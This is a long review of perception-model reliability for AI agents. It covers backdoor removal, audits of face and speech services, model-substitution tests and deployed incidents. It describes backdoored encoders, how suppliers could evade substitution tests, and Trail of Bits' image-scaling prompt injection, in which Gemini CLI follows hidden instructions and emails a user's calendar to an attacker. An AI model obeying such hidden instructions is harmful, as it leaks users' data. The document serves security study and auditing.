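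Distillation trains one network to imitate another. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used it to remove backdoors from image classifiers in *Neural Attention Distillation*. They fine-tuned a copy of the backdoored model on clean data, then used the copy as a teacher while retraining the original. They reported that this removed the backdoors they tried, using only 5% of the clean training data and without an obvious loss of accuracy. This result is much better than those for fine-tuning in the table, but it comes from classifiers and older attacks. As Feng and colleagues note, removal methods of this kind usually need labelled data, which a developer who downloads a general-purpose encoder often lacks. None of the four studies of multimodal models tested distillation, so its effect on a backdoor like BadVision is unknown.

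Developers can also filter the model's inputs instead of changing the model. JPEG compression stopped all the altered pictures Wang and colleagues had prepared for their poisoned connector, and it barely affected caption quality. When they prepared new pictures that allowed for the compression, the attack's success rate returned to between 82.5% and 93.0%, depending on the compression strength. Blurring the pictures failed in the same way. Such filters make the attack harder, but the backdoor remains in the model, and an attacker who adapts to the filter can still use it.

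Further training affects architectural backdoors the least, because the part that recognises the trigger has no adjustable weights. They are also the easiest to remove. The attack leaves the learned weights unchanged, so a developer can remove the backdoor by loading those weights into a trusted copy of the original code instead of the supplier's code. This only works if a trusted copy exists, and a new design may not have one. It doesn't work against VisualTrap, BadVision or a poisoned connector, whose backdoors are in the weights.

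## Measurements of commercial vision and speech services

Outsiders can learn a lot about a live service without attacking it, by sending it ordinary inputs whose correct answers they know and counting the mistakes. Any paying customer could run such an audit without the model's weights or the supplier's cooperation, though some suppliers' terms of service restrict it. The audit measures unintended weaknesses, and only in the version the supplier was running on the day of the test.

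### Face classification before and after a public audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three hosted services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese supplier Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. The test set contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the paper classed the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". The table gives the error rates from April and May 2017.

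| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would have missed the problem, and an older test set would have made the numbers in that column look better. Darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the subjects in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, compared with 21.3% in the new set. If each group's error rate had stayed the same, IBM's classifier would have had an overall error rate of about 5% on IJB-A's mix of people instead of 12.1%.

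Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether poorer image quality in the African portraits could explain the errors. The South African parliament's pictures were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included many people with darker skin and many with lighter skin. On those pictures, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. The portraits were also posed and well lit, so ordinary snapshots would probably produce more errors.

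The team sent its results to the three suppliers in December 2017 and published them, with the suppliers' names, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two suppliers, Amazon and Kairos.

| Service | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
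| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took about six months. All three also became more accurate overall, so the improvement for darker-skinned women did not come from making the services less accurate for other people. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men and about as many on darker-skinned women as the audited services had made a year earlier. This suggests that the audit prompted the improvements, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving.

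The suppliers might also have tuned their services to this kind of portrait. Nobody had shared the test set with them, but the 2018 paper described it well enough for them to rebuild it. IBM built a replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. Most of the difference seems to arise because IBM left out answers with a confidence score below 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. An agent developer who relies on IBM's figure would have to discard the same low-confidence answers and find another way to handle those faces.

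### Closed models and a common examiner

NIST, which scored the backdoor detectors in the TrojAI programme, also tests face recognition. Suppliers submit compiled programs, and NIST runs them all through the same test on its own computers, using photographs the suppliers have not seen. The suppliers keep their weights and methods secret.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka reported results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others, depending on the algorithm. Many of the algorithms had high rates of false matches for African American and Asian faces. Improvements in guessing gender are therefore weak evidence about the same suppliers'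 accuracy at recognising people.

Testers need a large collection of photographs because false matches are rare. By the rule of three, a tester who wants 95% confidence that a false-match rate is below one in 100,000 needs 300,000 comparisons with no false matches for each group. Few agent developers could lawfully collect enough photographs for this, let alone label them.

However, the program a supplier submits may not be the one its customers use. Participation is also voluntary, and Amazon had not submitted its hosted service for the 2019 report. Like other accuracy tests, this one would not expose a backdoor. A buyer learns how well a supplier's technology can perform on inputs no one has manipulated, but still has to check the delivered version.

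### Speech recognisers and who is speaking

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings for the speakers' age and gender and for length. Human experts had already transcribed the interviews, so the team could calculate the word error rate:

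WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the recogniser replaced, left out and added, and *N* is the number of words spoken.

The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate overall and Apple's the least. Switching suppliers could reduce errors, but even Microsoft's service had a higher error rate for Black speakers (27%) than Apple's had for white speakers (23%).

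Average error rates understate the difference for an agent, which needs a whole sentence to be usable. One possible threshold for a useless transcript is a word error rate above 50%. Averaged across the five services, the error rate exceeded that threshold for 23% of the recordings of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in the same words, such as "and my mother was a".

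| Service | Error on identical phrases, Black speakers | Error on identical phrases, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Vocabulary and grammar can't explain a gap on identical words. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the recognisers handled the sound of African American speech badly, probably because suppliers had trained them on too little of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with company disclosures about them, classifies this finding as undisclosed by the five suppliers both before and after its publication.

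The Black speakers in the study lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so regional differences might explain some of the gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using speakers from one region, Washington State, who read words from the same list. Averaged over the Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM services, the error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama nation and 23% for Mexican American speakers. The error rate for IBM's service was 21% for both Black and white speakers.

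The smaller gap is not good evidence of progress, because reading single words is easier than talking freely and each group had only four speakers. The tests also date from 2022, so the figures were three years old when published.

Conditions were much harder in recordings of nurses visiting patients at home. *Decoding disparities* reports a median error rate of 39% for Amazon's general transcription service and 47% for its medical one. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review that cites the same study, gives median error rates for the general service of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. The medical service did worse than the general one on these recordings, although the developer of an AI hospital receptionist might expect it to be the safer choice.

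Current services are much more accurate on average than earlier ones, but gaps between groups of speakers remain. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) compares 40 hosted and open systems on about 17 hours of private recordings. The best, ElevenLabs Scribe, had an average word error rate of 6.7%. Among selected systems, the extra error for non-native speakers ranged from 2.2 percentage points for Scribe to 8.0 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. A developer who tested only native speakers would miss much of the difference between these systems. The benchmark compares native with non-native speakers, so it can't show whether the gap Koenecke and colleagues measured between Black and white speakers has closed.

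Models that answer speech directly have a similar problem. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) describes an audit of two closed models, one of them OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, using spoken comprehension questions. The models answered 93.8% and 94.6% of questions correctly when the voices had General American accents, and 88.1% and 89.8% when they had Mandarin accents. The error rate almost doubled for both models, about the same ratio as in the 2020 study. The test used synthetic voices, which keep the wording and style constant but may not represent how real callers with those accents speak.

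Error rates also depend on what callers are saying. *mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark built from 250 conversations, separates ordinary speech from utterances in which a system is collecting a value, such as a date or telephone number. Google's service had an error rate of 6.4% on ordinary speech and 17.7% on collected values, while ElevenLabs had 16.6% on both. OpenAI and Deepgram were at about 34% on collected values. Google's advantage on ordinary speech is therefore of little use to an AI receptionist that has to record such values.

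### Services that change

An audit result can go out of date without any announcement. In *How Did the Model Change?* (2021), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared commercial services' answers from 2020 and 2021 and found significant changes in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Some services became less accurate.

The team then published a larger record, *HAPI* (Chen et al., 2022), containing 1,761,417 predictions that services from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others made between 2020 and 2022. The tasks included labelling images, recognising speech and classifying text. Each entry contains the input, the service's answer and its confidence. Several services became less accurate on particular datasets. Others kept the same average accuracy but began making mistakes on different kinds of input.

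An update can cause problems for an agent developer even if average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a captioner confuses red with orange, so the developer adds a rule that checks the product title whenever a caption mentions either colour. If an update fixes that error but introduces an equal number of confusions between blue and black, the rule will check for an error the captioner no longer makes and miss the new ones.

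Developers can detect such changes more easily by sending the same set of inputs at intervals. Suppose a recogniser gets 900 of 1,000 stored recordings right in March and 880 in June. Because the recordings are the same, the developer can see that the June version corrected 30 old errors and made 50 new ones. If the update had made the recogniser neither better nor worse overall, a split at least that uneven among the 80 changed results would occur only about 3% of the time. If each test had used 1,000 new recordings, a drop from 900 to 880 could easily be chance.

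The number of changed answers can still be misleading, as a dispute over ChatGPT showed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. In the paper's first edition, accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On their account, neither version could do the task, and accuracy fell because the default answer had changed.

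The paper's revised edition used both kinds of number, and accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on an even mixture, so the June result fits the objection well, but the March result doesn't. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the June version less often following instructions to reason step by step. That is still a change in behavior, and a different prompt might have recovered the lost accuracy.

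The same paper also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to add formatting marks around the code, and those marks alone could stop a program from running. A person would have easily deleted them, but an agent that passes the output straight to another program would have failed. For that agent's developer, the change was a fault even if the model wrote code as well as before. A voice agent could fail in the same way if its speech recogniser started writing "15" instead of "fifteen".

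After an update to the perception model, an agent's developer should test whether the whole agent still works, to see if something needs fixing. The developer should also test the perception model on a set that includes every kind of correct answer, which helps to show whether the model has lost an ability or changed its style.

### Which model is answering

A supplier may also serve something other than the model it names. Companies that host open-weight models can save money by quantizing the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits, or by substituting a smaller model. They can also fine-tune the model or add a watermark to its output. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) propose a test for such changes in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the weights, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source.

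The test needs a measure of similarity between two texts, *k*. A simple one counts the positions at which both texts have the same character. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, the difference between the two sources is

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much less similar answers are across two sources than within each source. It is zero, apart from sampling noise, if the sources are the same, and it rises if the service runs a different model.

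With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across the distortions the team tried, so in the median case it would miss about one altered model in four or five. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. For 11 of them, the answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would flag one or two of the 31 by chance. It doesn't show why the rest differed, and the cause could be a software setting or a deliberate attempt to save money.

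*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examined how a dishonest supplier could escape such tests. Tests based only on the text of answers had trouble detecting quantized models, whose answers closely resemble the originals. A supplier can also send only a share ε of requests to the cheaper model, which reduces the expected value of MMD² to ε² times its value under full substitution. At a share of 10%, that value is a hundred times smaller, and the customer needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution. If the supplier can recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model, collecting more answers doesn't help.

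Tests for model changes work better when the service also returns the probability the model gave to each word, because a small change to the weights can alter these probabilities without altering the text. Many services don't return them. Cai and colleagues also consider secure hardware that can certify which model it is running, but the supplier has to install it.

Both studies concern language models. Applying their methods to a hosted captioner or recogniser requires a reference for comparison. A developer using a hosted copy of Whisper can download the public weights and run the same recordings through both. With a closed recogniser, the only available reference is the service's own earlier output. Comparing against that output can detect a change but can't establish that the supplier ever ran the model it advertised.

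Speech services also differ widely in how often they return different transcripts for the same audio. *mu-bench* sent each of 4,270 utterances to the services twice in a row. The second transcript differed from the first in at most 0.3% of cases for Google, Azure and Deepgram, 20% for ElevenLabs and 45% for OpenAI. Overall error rates changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so most differences were harmless.

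If a developer transcribed 1,000 stored recordings again, 20 changed transcripts from Deepgram would be a strong sign of an update, since random variation should change no more than about three. But 450 changed transcripts would be normal for OpenAI, so the developer would need several transcripts of each recording and a test like Gao and colleagues' to notice a modest change in its service.

### Mistakes that several suppliers make

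As a precaution, the shopping agent could ask two perception services for the colour of a blanket and stop when they disagree. Suppose each service is wrong on 10% of photographs and their errors are independent. Of 10,000 photographs, both services would be wrong on 100 (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). Only one would be wrong on another 1,800, and the comparison could catch those errors.

More generally, if both services have an error rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share on which both are wrong is

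*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two services each get 10% of photographs wrong (*p* = 0.1) and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of photographs. A correlation of 0.15 between their errors raises that share to 2.35%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. At a correlation of 0.5, the second service is correct on 45% of the photographs that the first gets wrong.

The error rates in *Gender Shades* show how errors can be correlated across services. Face++ and IBM had overall error rates of 10.0% and 12.1%. If their errors had been independent across the whole test set, we would expect both services to misclassify about 15 of the same faces out of 1,270. But each made most of its errors on darker-skinned women. If we instead use the separate error rates for the four groups, divided by skin tone and gender, and assume independence only within each group, the expected number is 34.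 For all three services, the same calculation raises the expected number of shared errors from about one to about seven. These are estimates from published rates, and the true overlap would be larger if the same faces within a group were difficult for every service.

Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured shared failures directly. They used 11 of the HAPI datasets, covering text, images and speech, with answers from three commercial services for each. They counted how many of the three services were wrong on each input, then compared the counts with what they would expect if the services kept their individual error rates but failed independently. All three being right and all three being wrong were both more common than independence would predict.

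As the services became more accurate over time, they improved surprisingly little on inputs that all of them had got wrong, so a person whom every service misread was usually still misread. The gains were mostly on inputs that a competitor already handled, which did little for customers who could choose freely between suppliers.

Comparing two services can reveal an error even when both are wrong, as long as their answers differ. If one captioner called a maroon blanket red and the other called it brown, the agent would notice the disagreement. With only two possible labels, as in gender classification, two wrong answers are always the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports results for multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers can differ. On one set of questions, when two language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer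 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that errors were more alike when models shared an architecture or a supplier. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. These results come from text, so a developer can't assume the same percentages for captions or transcripts. But many vision-language models use encoders from the same few families, so they could make the same mistakes on ordinary pictures, as they do on transferred attacks. Before paying for a second service, a developer can run a few hundred typical inputs through both and count how many of the first one's errors the second repeats.

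## Incidents and demonstrations in deployed products

An audit can show how often a perception service makes mistakes, but the harm from those mistakes depends on the product that uses the service. The product's other software may act on a mistake, discard it or introduce a new one.

### Tape on a speed-limit sign

Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that technicians at McAfee, a security company, had tricked a Tesla into speeding by putting tape on a speed-limit sign. The team tested a Model S and a Model X, both from 2016. The camera that read the sign came from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. According to McAfee, more than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye's cameras.

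The team first made stickers that caused its own webcam-based sign classifier to misread signs. The same stickers fooled the Mobileye camera almost immediately, although the team had no access to the camera's model. The team then used fewer and fewer stickers to see when the attack would stop working, and found that one piece of black tape about two inches long was enough to make the camera read 35 mph as 85 mph.

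The misreading was dangerous because one Tesla feature let the driver set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver switched the feature on, the car started accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee could cause this only with the first version of the feature.

Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a similar misreading in a test at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. A drone projected a false sign onto a building, and a Mobileye system in a Renault reported a limit of 90 km/h instead of 30. The consequences were less serious because that system only informs the driver and can't accelerate the car. If Mobileye had tested its cameras on their own, it would have recorded the same kind of mistake in both cases.

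McAfee informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published its findings in February 2020. Both companies thanked the team, but neither planned to fix the existing system. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such signs correctly, and McAfee found no error in a very limited test of a 2020 camera. The newer versions did not help owners of the affected older Teslas, which kept their existing cameras. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*.

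McAfee called its work "highly academic" and did not report that anyone had used the tape to cause harm. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recogniser.

### Why published attacks failed on most cars

One successful demonstration doesn't show how many other cars have the same weakness. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States against three published attacks, each a pattern of stickers meant to stop a recogniser from detecting a sign. Carmakers keep their sign-recognition models secret, so the team prepared every attack on two public object detectors and relied on the attacks also working on the cars.

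Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both. The team tested two versions of each attack on these five pairings of car and sign, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past the sign three times for each combination, at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. Every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times.

| Attack | Success against other research models, as published | Combinations that worked on the cars |
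|---|---|---|
| RP<sub>2</sub> | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The attack with the best published results never worked on the cars, so success against research models was a poor guide to success against products. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original teams had not released their code. Errors in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the failure, because the rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones or better when Wang and colleagues repeated the original tests.

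They suggest that the cars' memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If they work with probability *q* at each of *k* independent moments, the car misses the sign with probability

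*q*<sup>*k*</sup>

With *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, this is only 35%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because the attack needs to succeed only once. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 65% even if *q* is only 0.1. Successive camera images are not independent, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but memory can still make a product hard to attack in one way and easy in another. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars.

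Memory can't be the whole explanation, because all six combinations tried on the one car without it failed, while both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The cars' recognisers may have differed too much from the public detectors.

The overall rate of 6.7% applies to an attacker who chooses a combination blindly. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition, and an attacker who could borrow or rent that car would soon find an attack that worked every time. Wang and colleagues told the car's manufacturer but, under their agreement with the companies, did not reveal which car it was, so owners can't learn from the paper whether they are affected. The team also estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the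 team tested one model from each of four.

### Whisper's invented sentences

The best-documented failure of a perception model in real products did not involve an attacker. Whisper, which OpenAI offers both as a hosted service and as a download, sometimes transcribes fluent sentences that nobody said.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) sent 13,140 short recordings to the hosted service in April and May 2023 for *Careless Whisper*. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team ran each recording twice. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand.

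The researchers confirmed that Whisper invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because their method missed cases in which Whisper invented the same words both times it transcribed a recording. They judged the invented text harmful in 38% of the transcripts that contained it. Some of this harmful text described violence, and some included made-up names, family relationships or illnesses. Some sounded like a video presenter or included instructions to visit a website, which could be a particular problem for an agent that treats the transcript as its user's instructions.

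The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses seem to explain much of the difference. Recordings of speakers with aphasia were 41% non-vocal on average, compared with 15% for the others, and the risk of invented text was higher in recordings with a larger non-vocal share.

The 1.4% rate applies to recordings that averaged only ten seconds. A 15-minute medical consultation contains 90 segments of that length. If each has an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.986<sup>90</sup>, or about 72%. This rough calculation may help explain the much higher rates in press reports. In the Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) quoted a researcher who had found invented text in eight of every ten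 public meeting transcripts he inspected. The investigation and the academic study are not fully independent, since Schellmann worked on both.

### From Whisper to the medical record

The Associated Press found that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based product from Nabla to turn conversations with patients into medical notes. Nabla estimated that clinicians had used the product for seven million visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", but it could not enforce this advice because anyone can download the weights. Another company, Hint Health, had added OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper to its medical software, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*.

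Nabla also erased the recordings, for what it called data safety reasons. A doctor who suspected that a sentence was invented could not replay the conversation, and an outside auditor could not later count such sentences. Burke and Schellmann did not identify a patient who had been harmed, and they noted that confidentiality makes the effects hard to study.

In its reply, Nabla (2024) said that it had trained its own model, starting from Whisper, on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. It described two further safeguards:

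- another model splits each note into separate facts and checks them against the transcript and the patient's context;
- the clinician reviews the note soon after the visit.

It said that clinicians could also store a recording with the patient's consent, and that its users had never reported invented text as a significant problem.

The automatic check can catch a fact that the note-writing model made up, but it's much less useful against the recogniser's mistakes. If the recogniser invents a sentence about a drug allergy, that sentence is in the transcript and appears to confirm the note. The main protection is then the clinician's memory, which isn't available when a voice agent acts on a transcript during a call.

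Nabla (2024) also ran its recogniser on the 187 recordings for which Whisper had invented text, and its reviewers found no invented text. This is good evidence that retraining helped, though no outsider has confirmed the result. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 187 recordings is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.6% on similar recordings. Health-ISAC, a security body for the health sector, cautioned in *Hacking Healthcare* (2024) against assuming that a product built on Whisper has all of Whisper's faults.

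*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* supports the value of retraining speech recognisers. It compared nursing notes that a language model wrote from different transcripts. On average, 2.35% of a note's content was invented when a person made the transcript, 2.51% when a recogniser adapted to the task made it, and 8.98% when the recogniser was used as supplied. Most of the invented content in the last case therefore came from using an unadapted recogniser, even though the language model wrote the notes.

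Customers may not ask for this kind of evidence. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general criticised the province's approval of 20 suppliers of AI note-taking tools for doctors. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 11 of them had not submitted the required third-party reports or security certification. According to CP24 (2026), the auditor also warned that giving too little weight to accuracy could lead to inaccurate tools being selected. The responsible minister replied that doctors make the final decisions. A critic of the audit objected that the tests were several years old and that the tools had since improved.

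*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that 47% of surveyed staff had seen invented content during an outpatient trial, including medications and allergies that nobody had discussed. This is the share of staff who noticed a problem at least once, so it can't be compared with an error rate per note. The nursing study shows that such errors can come from either the speech recogniser or the language model.

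### What later versions of Whisper do

OpenAI's hosted service improved quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues resubmitted the 187 problem recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance alone can't explain the drop. The team had selected recordings that failed at least once, so some would probably have passed a retest anyway, but the original results imply that 125 had failed both original tests. They credit a late-November update to Whisper, which older downloaded copies would not have received.

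Newer measurements of the downloadable versions look much worse, mainly because they use harder recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested five versions on 1,810 recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The table shows how often four of them output words anyway, and the last row gives their error rates on ordinary English speech.

| Test | OpenAI large-v2 | OpenAI large-v3 | OpenAI turbo | Mesolitica's retrained turbo |
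|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room, 42 recordings | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Music, 600 recordings | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds, 1,168 recordings | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Word error rate, English speech | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The earlier 1.4% came from recordings of people talking, so these rates don't contradict it. Zolkepli attributes the failure to the part of Whisper that writes the transcript. It works like a language model guided by the sound, and when the sound contains no words, it writes phrases that were common in its training data.

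Estimates of how often Whisper invents text vary widely, even for recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-v3 invented text for 86.88% of the test set. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a rate of 40.3% for the same model. The choice of sounds, their length and the definition of an error all affect the result. For example, if a lone full stop counts as invented text, all three OpenAI versions in Zolkepli's test failed on every recording.

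Mesolitica, which adapts Whisper for Malay, added recordings without speech to its training data. Of the five models, its version of turbo wrote words least often when there was no speech, but it also transcribed only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for OpenAI's large-v3. Zolkepli therefore trained models on both recordings without speech and synthetic speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best one wrote words for 2.4% of the quiet-room recordings and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%.

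Aparin and colleagues instead adjusted Whisper's internal vectors while it ran, which lowered their figure from 86.88% to 27.33% and slightly reduced accuracy on speech. Both kinds of repair require access to the model's weights.

The flaw may also spread to other models. Zolkepli points out that developers have trained Distil-Whisper and several other recognisers on transcripts that Whisper produced. Developers usually filter out the invented text first, but the new model then gets few examples that teach it to output nothing. The argument is plausible, but none of the five versions he tested was one of these models.

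Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favoured the competitors because the team had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed. More recent speech recognisers from other suppliers also have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of recordings in a test on noise.

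Many products reduce invented text by placing a voice detector in front of Whisper, so that silence never reaches it. Whisper's original software also has settings for discarding doubtful output. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, doesn't offer these settings. A developer who tests Whisper with the original software and then moves it to vLLM may therefore see more invented text with the same weights.

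### Instructions hidden by image scaling

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an attack that exploits a flaw entirely in the software around the model. Many AI products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Shrinking combines or discards pixels, so a picture can look harmless at full size and show readable text once it is smaller. Trail of Bits made pictures whose hidden text contained instructions for the model.

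The firm showed that the attack worked in several Google products, including the Gemini app's web version, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and in Genspark, an agent from another company. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agent followed instructions hidden in the picture and emailed data from the user's calendar to an attacker. It did not need the user's approval because its connection to Zapier, a service that links different programs, was set to approve every action automatically.

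The model correctly read the text in the picture it received. A test that gave the model full-size pictures directly would have found nothing wrong, and neither would a moderator looking at the original file. A more accurate model might even help the attacker, because it would read small text better. To find the fault, a tester has to upload a file as a user would and inspect the preprocessed picture.

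Customers often can't see the picture the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large picture while the model used the small one, and SecurityWeek notes that users of command-line tools may never see the smaller version. Trail of Bits had to work out from the outside how each product shrank its pictures. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea behind the attack to a 2020 paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig.

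Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, or at least showing users exactly what the model will receive. A preview offers little protection when an agent browses thousands of pictures by itself. The firm also advises more generally that text in a picture should not be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it, and this advice suits agents better.

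Trail of Bits lists the work as a disclosure concerning Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark, but does not report any fixes. AllMind AI, a secondary source and therefore weak evidence, says Google acknowledged the research but considered it a risk only for users who had turned off safeguards. Trail of Bits says the automatic approval came from Zapier's default configuration. If both accounts are right, a user could have lost the safeguard by accepting Zapier's defaults.

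### How often attacks happen in the wild

These cases show that flaws in perception models, or in the software around them, can reach widely used products. They can't show how common such flaws are, because researchers chose products they expected to be interesting and tend to publish the flaws they find. Wang and colleagues are an exception, since they reported 28 failed attacks along with the two that worked. The OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) records the Ontario findings in a public incident monitor, but lists of incidents can't show how common failures are either, because they leave out the times people used such tools without trouble.

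None of the cases involved an attack through the supplier. The tape and the hidden instructions were researchers' demonstrations, and the text Whisper made up was accidental. In an August 2026 interview, *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Help Net Security asked Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security firm Zentera Systems, which supply-chain risks were causing incidents among his customers. Lee said that most attacks hit developers' everyday tools and public software packages, and that manipulated model weights remained mainly a subject of research and conference demonstrations.

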